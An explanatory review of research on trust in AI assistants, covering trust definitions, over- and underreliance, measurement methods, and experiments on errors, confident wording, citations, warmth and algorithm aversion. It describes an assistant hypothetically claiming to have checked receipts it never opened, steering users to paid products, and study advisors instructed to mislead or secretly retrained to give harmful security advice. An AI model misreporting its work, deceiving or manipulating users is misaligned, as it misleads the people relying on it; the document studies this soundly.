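# Trust in AI assistants, and how visible errors and apparent commercial bias erode it

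## What does it mean to trust an AI assistant, and how is trust measured?

An AI assistant is a conversational product that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to look things up, draft documents, write code, choose what to buy and decide whether a symptom needs a doctor. Users often cannot tell whether a reply is right, and checking it may take as long as doing the work unaided, so using an assistant usually requires some trust. Discovering that an answer was wrong, or that it served somebody other than the user, can damage that trust. Research on both problems draws most of its terms from older work on trust between people and trust in machines.

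### Trust as a willingness to be vulnerable

The most widely used definition of trust comes from organisational psychology. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", based on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor them. By this definition, asking an assistant how much ibuprofen to give a child requires trust because a wrong answer could harm the child, while asking for a limerick requires none because the user has nothing to lose.

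Trust in this sense requires more than predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him any. An assistant that always recommended its owner's products would be predictable in the same way.

In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust depends partly on the truster's general readiness to trust and partly on how they judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means competence within a particular domain. An assistant fails on ability when a student asks for a literature review and it cites papers that do not exist. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses this risk to illustrate what delegating to a language model involves.

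Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes that the trusted party wants to do them good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Suppose a user asks which mattress suits a bad back, and the assistant recommends one because its maker pays the company behind the assistant, although a cheaper one would work just as well. The assistant has failed to show goodwill, even if it knows everything about mattresses.

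Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, which includes matching words to deeds. For example, a user asks an assistant to compare a list of expenses with scanned receipts, and the assistant says that every figure matches, although it never opened the receipts. Even if the figures do match, the assistant has misrepresented what it did.

Mayer and colleagues held that competence, benevolence and integrity can vary independently, but users of AI may not distinguish all three. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item trust scale whose designers drew on the 1995 model. Ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, close to the maximum of 1, so the researchers merged the two and kept competence separate. One possible reason is that users hadn't known the AI for long, since the 1995 model predicts that people need time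 with somebody before they can judge benevolence. For now, it is safer to assume that users distinguish whether an assistant is competent from whether it is honest and on their side, and perhaps make few finer distinctions.

The 1995 definition also assumes that the truster sees the other party as having a will of its own, which fits software awkwardly. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review of how people work with machines, avoids this problem by defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See matched ability to a machine's performance (what it does), integrity to its process (how it works), and benevolence to its purpose (why its designers built it). Applied to an assistant, trust is a user's willingness to depend on it when its answer could be wrong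 or self-serving.

### Reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is what the user does, such as adopting an answer, paying for a subscription or skipping a check. Lee and See wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They described a chain from beliefs to attitude to intention to behaviour, with other influences entering along the way. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

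Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See cited the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of distrust was paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

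Trust can be about right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See therefore added resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A user who relies on an assistant's French translations but doubts its legal citations shows functional specificity. A user who reconsiders their trust when the company replaces the underlying model shows temporal specificity.

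For reliance, the bookkeeping is simpler. An answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. Suppose a user puts 100 yes-or-no questions to an assistant, with these invented results:

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | 68 (appropriate) | 12 (underreliance) | 80 |
| **Answer is wrong** | 14 (overreliance) | 6 (appropriate) | 20 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The underreliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 12 of 80, or 15%. One cause of such rejections is algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err even though it outperforms the alternative.

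This user can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, accepting 85% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The totals are misleading because the user accepts 82 answers and the assistant is right 80 times, which looks like nearly perfect calibration. Since rejecting a "yes" means settling on "no", the user finishes with 74 correct answers, 68 from accepting right answers and 6 from rejecting wrong ones. Accepting everything would have produced 80, but it would also have raised the overreliance rate to 100% and left the user with no defence if the assistant got worse.

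People sometimes agree with an assistant because they already held the same view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Ten used the four cases above, and ten others also considered the user's own first answer. Suppose the user in the example, who accepted 14 wrong answers, had already got nine of those questions wrong alone. The assistant then misled the user only five times. If the user also started out right on the six questions where they rejected a wrong answer, they kept a correct view in 6 of 11 cases, or 55%. Researchers call this share relative self-reliance. Its counterpart, relative AI reliance, is the share of their own mistakes that users correct when the assistant gives the right answer.

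### How researchers measure trust and reliance

The quickest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of risk warnings on health information, participants rated eleven statements on a five-point scale, including "I would confidently act on the advice I was given by them." De Duro and Veltri built a questionnaire specifically for language models in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025). It covers both cognitive trust (a judgment of reliability) and affective trust (an emotional bond).

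*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes a twelve-item trust scale and a three-item version of it. Scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, and scores on the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system. The review also warns that a high or low score does not by itself show that the respondent has good judgment. An enthusiast may rate a good assistant and a bad one equally highly. A single rating also averages over every task the respondent has in mind.

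Advice-taking experiments look at behaviour instead. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants 30 two-option reasoning questions and recorded an answer and a confidence rating for each. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes apiece, and answered again. The researchers measured whether the participant ended on the advisor's side and how far their confidence had moved. Where the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

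weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first guess toward the assistant's answer, from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully). A person who guesses 200, hears 300 from the assistant and settles on 275 has moved 75 of the possible 100, so the weight of advice is 0.75.

This design assumes a separate moment of decision and often a known right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that ordinary use of a language model has neither. Someone who drafts a job application with an assistant may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and absorb the framing without noticing. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) also argues that outcome measures cannot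 distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance. The choice of participants is another weakness. They were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and many of the tasks had little to do with their expertise.

One proxy for trust is willingness to pay for advice, which gives people somewhat more to lose. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants first received free investment advice, then said whether they would pay for it and how much. They offered about 1.0 game coins on average for an AI adviser that gave no explanations and about 1.8 for AI advisers that did. The researchers took the gap as a sign of trust. But willingness to pay also depends on how useful or entertaining the advice is and what free alternatives exist, and people can pay for advice and still check it line by line.

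Researchers can measure trust by recording whether people open the sources behind an answer or look elsewhere for confirmation. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people using an AI search tool for product research tended to accept the first answer they received, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low. This kind of evidence is ambiguous, because users may skip checking when they trust the answer, already know the subject or don't care much, and those who click on a source may not read it.

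All of these methods put people in an artificial setting. Logs of real conversations avoid this problem. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked. A language model sorted those replies into accepting, checking ("What is your source?") and challenging ("The notice says Monday"), and classed 28.7% of them as checking or challenging.

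The other 71.3% is not a measure of trust. The label "accepting" covers any user who carried on, whatever they privately thought, and the logs don't include source clicks or outside searches. The analysis leaves out answers that got no reply, so it misses users who lost faith and closed the window. The conversations come from people who shared them publicly or agreed to their collection, and these people may not be typical.

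### Why a rating and a behaviour can part

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both in one experiment. Participants chatted with ChatGPT, chatted with another participant or got no advice, then decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They rated the AI adviser 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human one, a large gap for this kind of research. But average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice.

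Trust may still affect behaviour. When advisers suggested a sum, the AI and the humans suggested almost the same one (£36.70 and £35.90 on average), and participants' initial preferences strongly predicted their final decisions. A difference in trust can show up in behaviour only when following one adviser would lead to a different decision from following the other.

Trust ratings and behaviour can also move in opposite directions, because reliance depends on things that trust does not. Ibrahim and colleagues include saving time and reducing workload among these. A student who catches an invented citation may trust the assistant less, but then use it more and check it less during exam week. Someone whose opinion of an assistant rises may give it more serious work and check that work more carefully. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), an interview-style study of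 users who had encountered fabricated answers, one participant had become "a bit suspicious" but did not use ChatGPT any less. Another trusted it fully where a mistake was acceptable and "more like 70-80%" where the answer had to be correct.

In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, advisors also changed participants' first answers more easily when participants were less sure of them. When an advisor's opening message contained flattery, the odds of persuading the participant were about two and a half times as high. The flattery was not randomly assigned, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that conversation can lead people to adopt an answer without forming a considered view of whether to trust its source. A drop in trust ratings after an error or an advertisement is therefore weak evidence of how much less people will use an assistant.

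### Why an assistant is a hard case

A pilot can learn where an autopilot fails because it has one job, but an AI assistant answers questions on any subject. Mayer and colleagues stressed that trust should be specific to a domain, yet nothing in a chat window marks the boundaries between domains. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of an illusion of universal competence, citing research in which people struggled to predict a model's performance in one area from its successes and failures in another.

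The failures are uneven even within a single answer. One of the questions Jones and colleagues used was which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth scaled down to the same size. The language model argued for the correct answer, and its argument was mostly sound, but it repeatedly gave the scaled height of Mount Everest as about 0.15 millimetres, nearly four times the true figure of around 0.04.

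People often hesitate or get vague when they don't know a subject well, and listeners use these cues to judge what they hear. Language models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as the systems improve, because the surrounding text will be more convincing.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about two people who deal with each other directly. The user of an assistant deals with software, while a company decides how to train it, whether to sell advertising around it and what it may promote. Users can judge ability from the software alone, but to judge benevolence or integrity they have to consider the company too. Under the 1995 definition, a company that sought profit at all costs would lack integrity to any user who rejected that principle. Users can draw on persuasion knowledge, which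 is their recognition that someone is trying to influence them and their understanding of how, but only if something prompts it. A paid recommendation can be accurate, well argued and worded exactly like an unpaid one, which leaves the user with no mistake to notice.

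## How do people judge an assistant whose answers they cannot check?

People who use an AI assistant often don't find out when it is wrong. They tend to ask about things they don't already know, and a wrong answer about a historical date may never have a consequence that reveals the mistake. Whether they can learn how reliable an assistant is depends on what evidence they get, and Jones and colleagues varied that evidence in four experiments.

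### Learning from an advisor's track record

The 30 two-option questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. Students who tried them in advance got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Each participant had five conversations with an advisor, and the first four gave it a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so a bad advisor did not stand out by disagreeing more. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always opposed the participant's original answer. The table shows how many participants then switched to the advisor's side.

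| Experiment and type of advice | Feedback on earlier answers | Advisor always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI conversation, unsure participants | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. AI conversation, unsure participants | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. AI conversation, confident and correct participants | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. AI conversation, confident and correct participants | No | 38% | – | 48% |
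| 3. One-line AI hint, confident and correct participants | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3. One-line AI hint, confident and correct participants | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4. AI conversation, confident participants | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4. Human conversation, confident participants | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates learned the correct answer after every conversation. They had felt least sure about the fifth question. Participants took the advisor's track record into account, but 61% still switched to the advisor's answer after seeing it get all four earlier questions wrong. Unsure people would sometimes switch anyway, so Jones and colleagues set a baseline of (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the participant's initial confidence from 0 to 1. This assumes that chance switching ranges from never, for someone who is certain, to half the time, for someone with no idea. The baseline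 averaged 40%, so even a discredited advisor had some influence.

A good record also made people easier to mislead. When an advisor that had been right four times argued for a false answer, 23 of the 24 participants in that situation adopted it.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but withheld the correct answers. By the fifth conversation, participants followed all three advisors equally, regardless of their track records, even though they had shown some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the first four conversations, which covered questions they held firm views on, an opposing advisor persuaded them 83% of the time when it argued for the truth and 53% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Afterwards, they also rated the accurate advisor as wrong less often than the other two. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their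 own answer, but not confident enough to conclude that an advisor who disagreed with it was unreliable.

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students might have differed. Experiment 3 removed this doubt by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion much harder, because the final question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, only 21% gave in to an advisor with a bad record, which was not significantly above the new baseline of about 3%. Without feedback, 48% gave in to an advisor that had been wrong every time and 38% to an accurate one, a difference small enough to be chance. These students had started out confident in their answers. Among the unsure students in Experiment 2, the figure equivalent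 to the 48% was 89%.

Some participants in Experiment 3 got no conversation, only a line stating which answer was correct. A good record made these hints more persuasive too, and the researchers found no clear sign that it had a larger effect in conversation. So people may have learned how far to follow a signal, as they would with a barometer, without building up any rapport. Overall, though, conversation persuaded far more people than the hints did, 42% against 17%.

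Experiment 4 switched to American adults recruited online and compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up siding with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. A perfect record helped the AI a great deal but the humans only a little. One explanation is that the human advisors often knew little about the subject and weakened the effect of a good record with bad arguments, such as claiming that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

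Experiment 4 also tested whether trust builds up. The AI won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any record, and 90% after four correct answers, which was not a significant rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". This is slightly too strong, because most of the opening arguments in this comparison were for true answers, which are easier to defend, while only half of the final ones were. Correcting for this gives a rise from 74% to 90%, just large enough to be significant. A good record may therefore increase reliance a little, but most of the reliance was there from the start.

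### Mistaken or dishonest?

After Experiment 1, participants rated how likely it was that the advisor's false statements came from honest error, and how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to mislead. For the advisor that was always wrong, honest error averaged 5.7 out of 7 and instruction averaged 5.9. Instruction was the correct explanation, since the model could have answered the questions properly if asked. Participants had a hint of this in the consent form, which stated that the study involved some deception.

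In terms of Mayer and colleagues' model, people could see that the advisor was untrustworthy but not whether it lacked ability or integrity, because a wrong answer looks the same in either case. Even a user who notices that a shopping assistant gave poor advice may therefore blame a glitch when the assistant was steering them towards a product.

### How far the experiments generalise

The finding that people don't adjust without feedback comes only from students at one American university, since everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and all five conversations were in one sitting. Real users may use an assistant for months and have money or health at stake.

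The advisor was also unusual because it was instructed to persuade as effectively as possible and explicitly allowed to give false information. An ordinary assistant makes mistakes by accident and may hedge or back down when a user objects. The experiments therefore probably overstate how likely people are to still believe a typical error after discussing it with an assistant. However, participants had read a warning that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically, and the warning did not protect them.

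Participants in the experiments got either immediate, authoritative feedback or none. Outside experiments, feedback usually falls somewhere in between. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the assistant's edits, and it takes months to see whether diet advice works. Feedback can also arrive too late to help. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed court decisions that an AI system had invented, and in 2023 a federal court sanctioned them.

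Without feedback, users have to judge an answer by whether it sounds right, which works only for people who already know something about the subject. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that a true argument was only about one percentage point more persuasive than a false one for participants who were 50% confident in their own answer, but about 17 points more persuasive for those who were 90% confident. Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were not.

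### Fluent argument and a confident tone

Uninformed readers can judge little from the content of an answer, so its presentation carries more weight. People who had been right switched to a wrong answer more than twice as often when it came with an argument in a conversation as when the same answer came in a one-line hint. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisors' (a median of 237 characters against 56) and used mathematics far more often. This may help explain why it persuaded more people, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of knowledge. The number of messages in a conversation made little difference.

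In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one illustrated scenario, with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable and the reasoning behind that verdict. The wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Compared with neutral wording, confident wording cut the odds that a reader would report an error in the reasoning by roughly 40%, but it had almost no effect on how much readers said they trusted the system. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore not have shown that the confident tone made people less watchful.

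People can judge answers better when the wording reflects how confident the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in the answers of three language models with the models' own confidence, and found that people's confidence was generally further from the models' actual accuracy. When the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence in each answer, this gap narrowed for all three models, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Designs that express uncertainty build on this result.

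### Citations that nobody opens

A citation should be a better guide than tone, because a reader can check it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is why people trust answers with citations. Participants received a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant to the answer and others random. Trust was significantly higher when citations were present, even when they were random. Much of the effect therefore cannot have come from the support the citations gave.

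Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed bad citations and lowered trust, or people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check. Ding and colleagues recorded who checked but did not assign anyone to do so. Their starting hypothesis was closer to the second explanation, because they treated checking as a form of monitoring, which people do less when they trust.

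In real conversations, AI assistants allude to sources much more often than they link to them. Biswas and Lin found language that invoked research, experts or reports in 31.9% of the answers they studied, but a web address in only 1.33%. The true gap is probably smaller, because about a third of the phrases their software flagged as attributions were false flags in a small check, and exported conversations can lose links that the user saw on screen. Allowing for the false flags, they put the ratio at somewhere between 10 and 20 to one. A phrase such as "studies suggest" gives the reader no source to check, but it may well raise trust if random citations can.

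### Agreement with what the user already thinks

Park and colleagues also studied whether readers judge a model by its reasoning or by its conclusion. They planted an error in most of the explanations, either a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Readers said whether they saw an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

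Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82) and less strongly with whether the reader had reported an error (−0.45). This fits the idea that people trust a model when it reaches their own conclusion, and don't look closely at its reasoning. But these are correlations, and people who already trust AI may be more willing to accept its verdict. Moral questions also have no answer key, so readers have little to go on except their own views.

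Judging a source by whether it agrees with you can be reasonable. If most of your beliefs on a subject are right, a source that keeps contradicting them is probably bad. Jones and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people could tell good human advisors from bad ones without feedback, apparently by trusting those who confidently agreed with them. The method fails where the user's own beliefs are unreliable. On Jones and colleagues' questions, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so someone who judged advisors by agreement would have marked down a good one almost as often as a bad one.

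### Warmth and existing trust

*The Decision to Verify* describes an experiment in which 199 participants answered six obscure factual questions. A chatbot offered an answer to each, and three of the six were wrong. For example, when the question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the chatbot might name the malaria mosquito instead of a tigress from Champawat. Participants were free to check any answer by questioning the chatbot further, searching the web or consulting another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

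Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers elsewhere. Checking depended mainly on the person, with 82 participants consulting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an outside page and more likely to ask the chatbot further questions, which meant relying on the same source that might have been wrong. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it."

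Trust helped participants when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as one would expect if their trust did not track its accuracy. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. However, the researchers treated trust as an attitude that participants brought to the task but measured it afterward, so those who had just caught the chatbot in several errors may have given it lower trust scores as a result.

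Half the participants had a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Warmth also roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The researchers call this influence subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining their decisions, and four of them had found it off-putting. The evidence is weaker than for trust, since the effect on agreement with wrong answers was only just statistically significant. The effect for right answers was nearly the same size but just short of significance, so warmth may simply make people more likely to agree with a chatbot, whether it is right or wrong.

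Participants who opened a larger number of ordinary websites to check answers were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict. Those who tended to consult a second AI did better. Most people who started the study dropped out when they learned they had to install a tracking extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

### How often users question answers in real conversations

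Biswas and Lin's logs show a similar unevenness outside the laboratory. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of answers overall, but the rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. After a user challenged one answer, another challenge was much more likely, mostly because some conversations were contentious throughout.

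The wording of an answer barely predicted how the user would react. Users asked for evidence slightly more often after expressions of uncertainty, and they both asked for evidence and objected more often after refusals. But a statistical model that used only such features scored just 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation were slightly better, at 0.592.

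Highly sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than writing help (5.2%). One likely reason is that technical mistakes are easier to notice than mediocre writing, because a faulty command produces an error message. The logs don't record whether the answers were correct, so they cannot show whether users doubted the right ones.

### Errors that cost no trust

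In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), fifteen people who were not security professionals set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. They had five tasks and no internet access. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the automatic screen lock.

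Participants noticed some of this. The researchers classed them as trusting the chatbot in 34 of 42 cases while its advice was good, and in 11 of 28 after it switched to harmful advice. Yet participants followed the harmful advice in 16 of 30 tasks. (The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent, since it also reports that eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some, which would make at least 20.) One person distrusted the firewall instructions but followed them anyway, having no experience with firewalls. No participant realized that somebody had tampered with the chatbot. The numbers are only a rough guide, because the study had so few participants and the bad advice always came last.

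Five of the six participants whom the chatbot told to relax or disable the screen lock distrusted this advice, because the risk of an unlocked computer is obvious. Only two of six distrusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which is wrong but sounds sensible because it seems to offer extra protection.

Participants also judged the chatbot by the part of its advice that they could test. Their trust tended to rise when they found a setting in the menu it had named, even if changing that setting was a bad idea. One participant's rating went up after the chatbot recommended disabling the screen lock, apparently because its directions for finding the option were accurate. Another lost all trust in it after trying to follow its correct directions in the wrong program.

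Trust responds to the errors people perceive, which may be very different from the errors an assistant makes. Park and colleagues' results fit this. Readers reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations. Compared with sound explanations, contradictions lowered trust by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, invented details by about 1.0, and missing steps by about 0.4. Readers may also consider contradictions worse mistakes than missing steps, so visibility may not fully explain the difference. The researchers asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, so readers probably miss more errors in everyday life.

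Users don't lose trust over errors they don't notice, so they may prefer the worse of two assistants. Suppose one assistant gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and the errors are so obvious that the user catches nine. Another gets 25 in 100 wrong but explains itself so smoothly that the user catches only five. The second assistant seems more reliable because the user notices about half as many errors, although it makes two and a half times as many.

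## How far does trust fall after a visible error?

The best-known research on how people react after noticing an error is older than today's AI assistants and concerns statistical forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which people watched a statistical model make mistakes and then decided whether to stake money on it.

### Watching a model make mistakes

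In the first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers, using real business students' applications to predict how each student had ranked among their classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that made the same predictions from the same data. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, each followed by the true result. Another group made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, with a $1 bonus for each forecast within five percentiles of the true rank.

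Participants who had seen the model forecast were significantly less likely to choose it. This cost them money, because the model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own earned $1.38. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, even though humans made almost twice as much error as the model on that task. They also found it when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, but as a group they were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

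Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The table compares the control groups with groups that saw only the forecaster in question. It leaves out the second study, which had no control group.

| Study | Model: control group | Model: after seeing it | Human: control group | Human: after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Business students | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
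| 3a. Airline passengers | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| 3b. Airline passengers, larger sample | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| 4. Business students, another person as rival | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was lower by 0.37 points on average, and confidence in the human by 0.16, although the humans made larger errors. These modest drops could still change many bets. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human, so a small loss of confidence in the model could be enough to make someone switch to the human.

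The loss of confidence was also partly justified. In the first study, the control group guessed that the model would land within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. People who had watched it guessed 28%, and the true figure was about 18%, so watching the model made their estimates more accurate. But people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own misjudged the comparison, putting their own success rate at 32% when it was about 14%.

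### Preferring the algorithm before it errs

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite preference. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the person's actual weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. The preference also appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. Other researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the result expected algorithm aversion.

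The two papers are compatible because people often start out favouring the algorithm and lose some or all of that preference when they see it err. The people guessing weights never saw the algorithm fail. Neither did the control groups in the 2015 studies, and Logg and colleagues point out that those groups chose the model more often than the human. Later authors have nevertheless cited the 2015 paper as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

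Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make a mistake. In Logg and colleagues' own experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who discounted the advice and were less accurate as a result.

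Most explanations for the mixed results point to circumstances. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a systematic review by Burton and colleagues, whose five causes of aversion include false expectations, a lack of incentives and a lack of perceived control. Consistent with the last cause, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also describes both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation as dependent on context, with aversion often stronger among experts. Wording may matter too. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites an experiment in which the descriptions of the human and the algorithm affected how competent each seemed, which could produce aversion in one study and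 appreciation in another.

### A few confidently wrong answers

An assistant's answer to a factual question is usually either right or wrong, unlike a statistical forecast, which is always off by some amount. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied errors in such answers with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions one at a time, each with a simulated AI system's answer and the system's confidence as a percentage. For each one, they judged whether the answer was correct, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the truth and won or lost their bet. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

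In the control group, the system was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was generally higher for right answers (45–85%) than for wrong ones (20–55%). A second group saw the same kind of answers except on questions 11 to 15, which the system got wrong with 70–100% confidence. After those questions, bets averaged about 5 cents in this group and 7 cents in the control group. The second group was also worse at judging when the system was right, with 78% of judgments correct compared with 89% in the control group.

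These five answers added few errors to the total. Participants saw about 18 wrong answers over the whole game in the control group and about 22 in the second group. Even so, the control group learned to bet more as the game went on. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from the system signalling that it was right when it was wrong, which made its confidence harder to use.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The second column of the table shows the estimated change from each participant's earlier bets.

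| Confidently wrong answers | Change in bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Total winnings from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

A single bad answer had no clear effect. The drop in trust grew until the fifth bad answer and then levelled off. Recovery was slow. After at least 25 ordinary answers, participants who had seen five bad ones were still betting 1.5 cents less than the control group. Their judgment of the system recovered sooner than their bets, with 90% of their late judgments correct, compared with 92% in the control group.

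A third group saw five correct answers given with only 10–40% confidence. Their bets also fell, though by less. Their later winnings were nearly as low, at about 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confidently wrong answers and 5.2 in the control group. An assistant that hedges when it is right may therefore annoy users less than one that is confidently wrong, but still leave them with answers they can't use well.

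Distrust also spread from one topic to the other. When the system was confidently wrong only about mathematics or only about trivia, participants bet 0.94 cents less on that topic and 0.53 cents less, more than half as large a drop, on the other.

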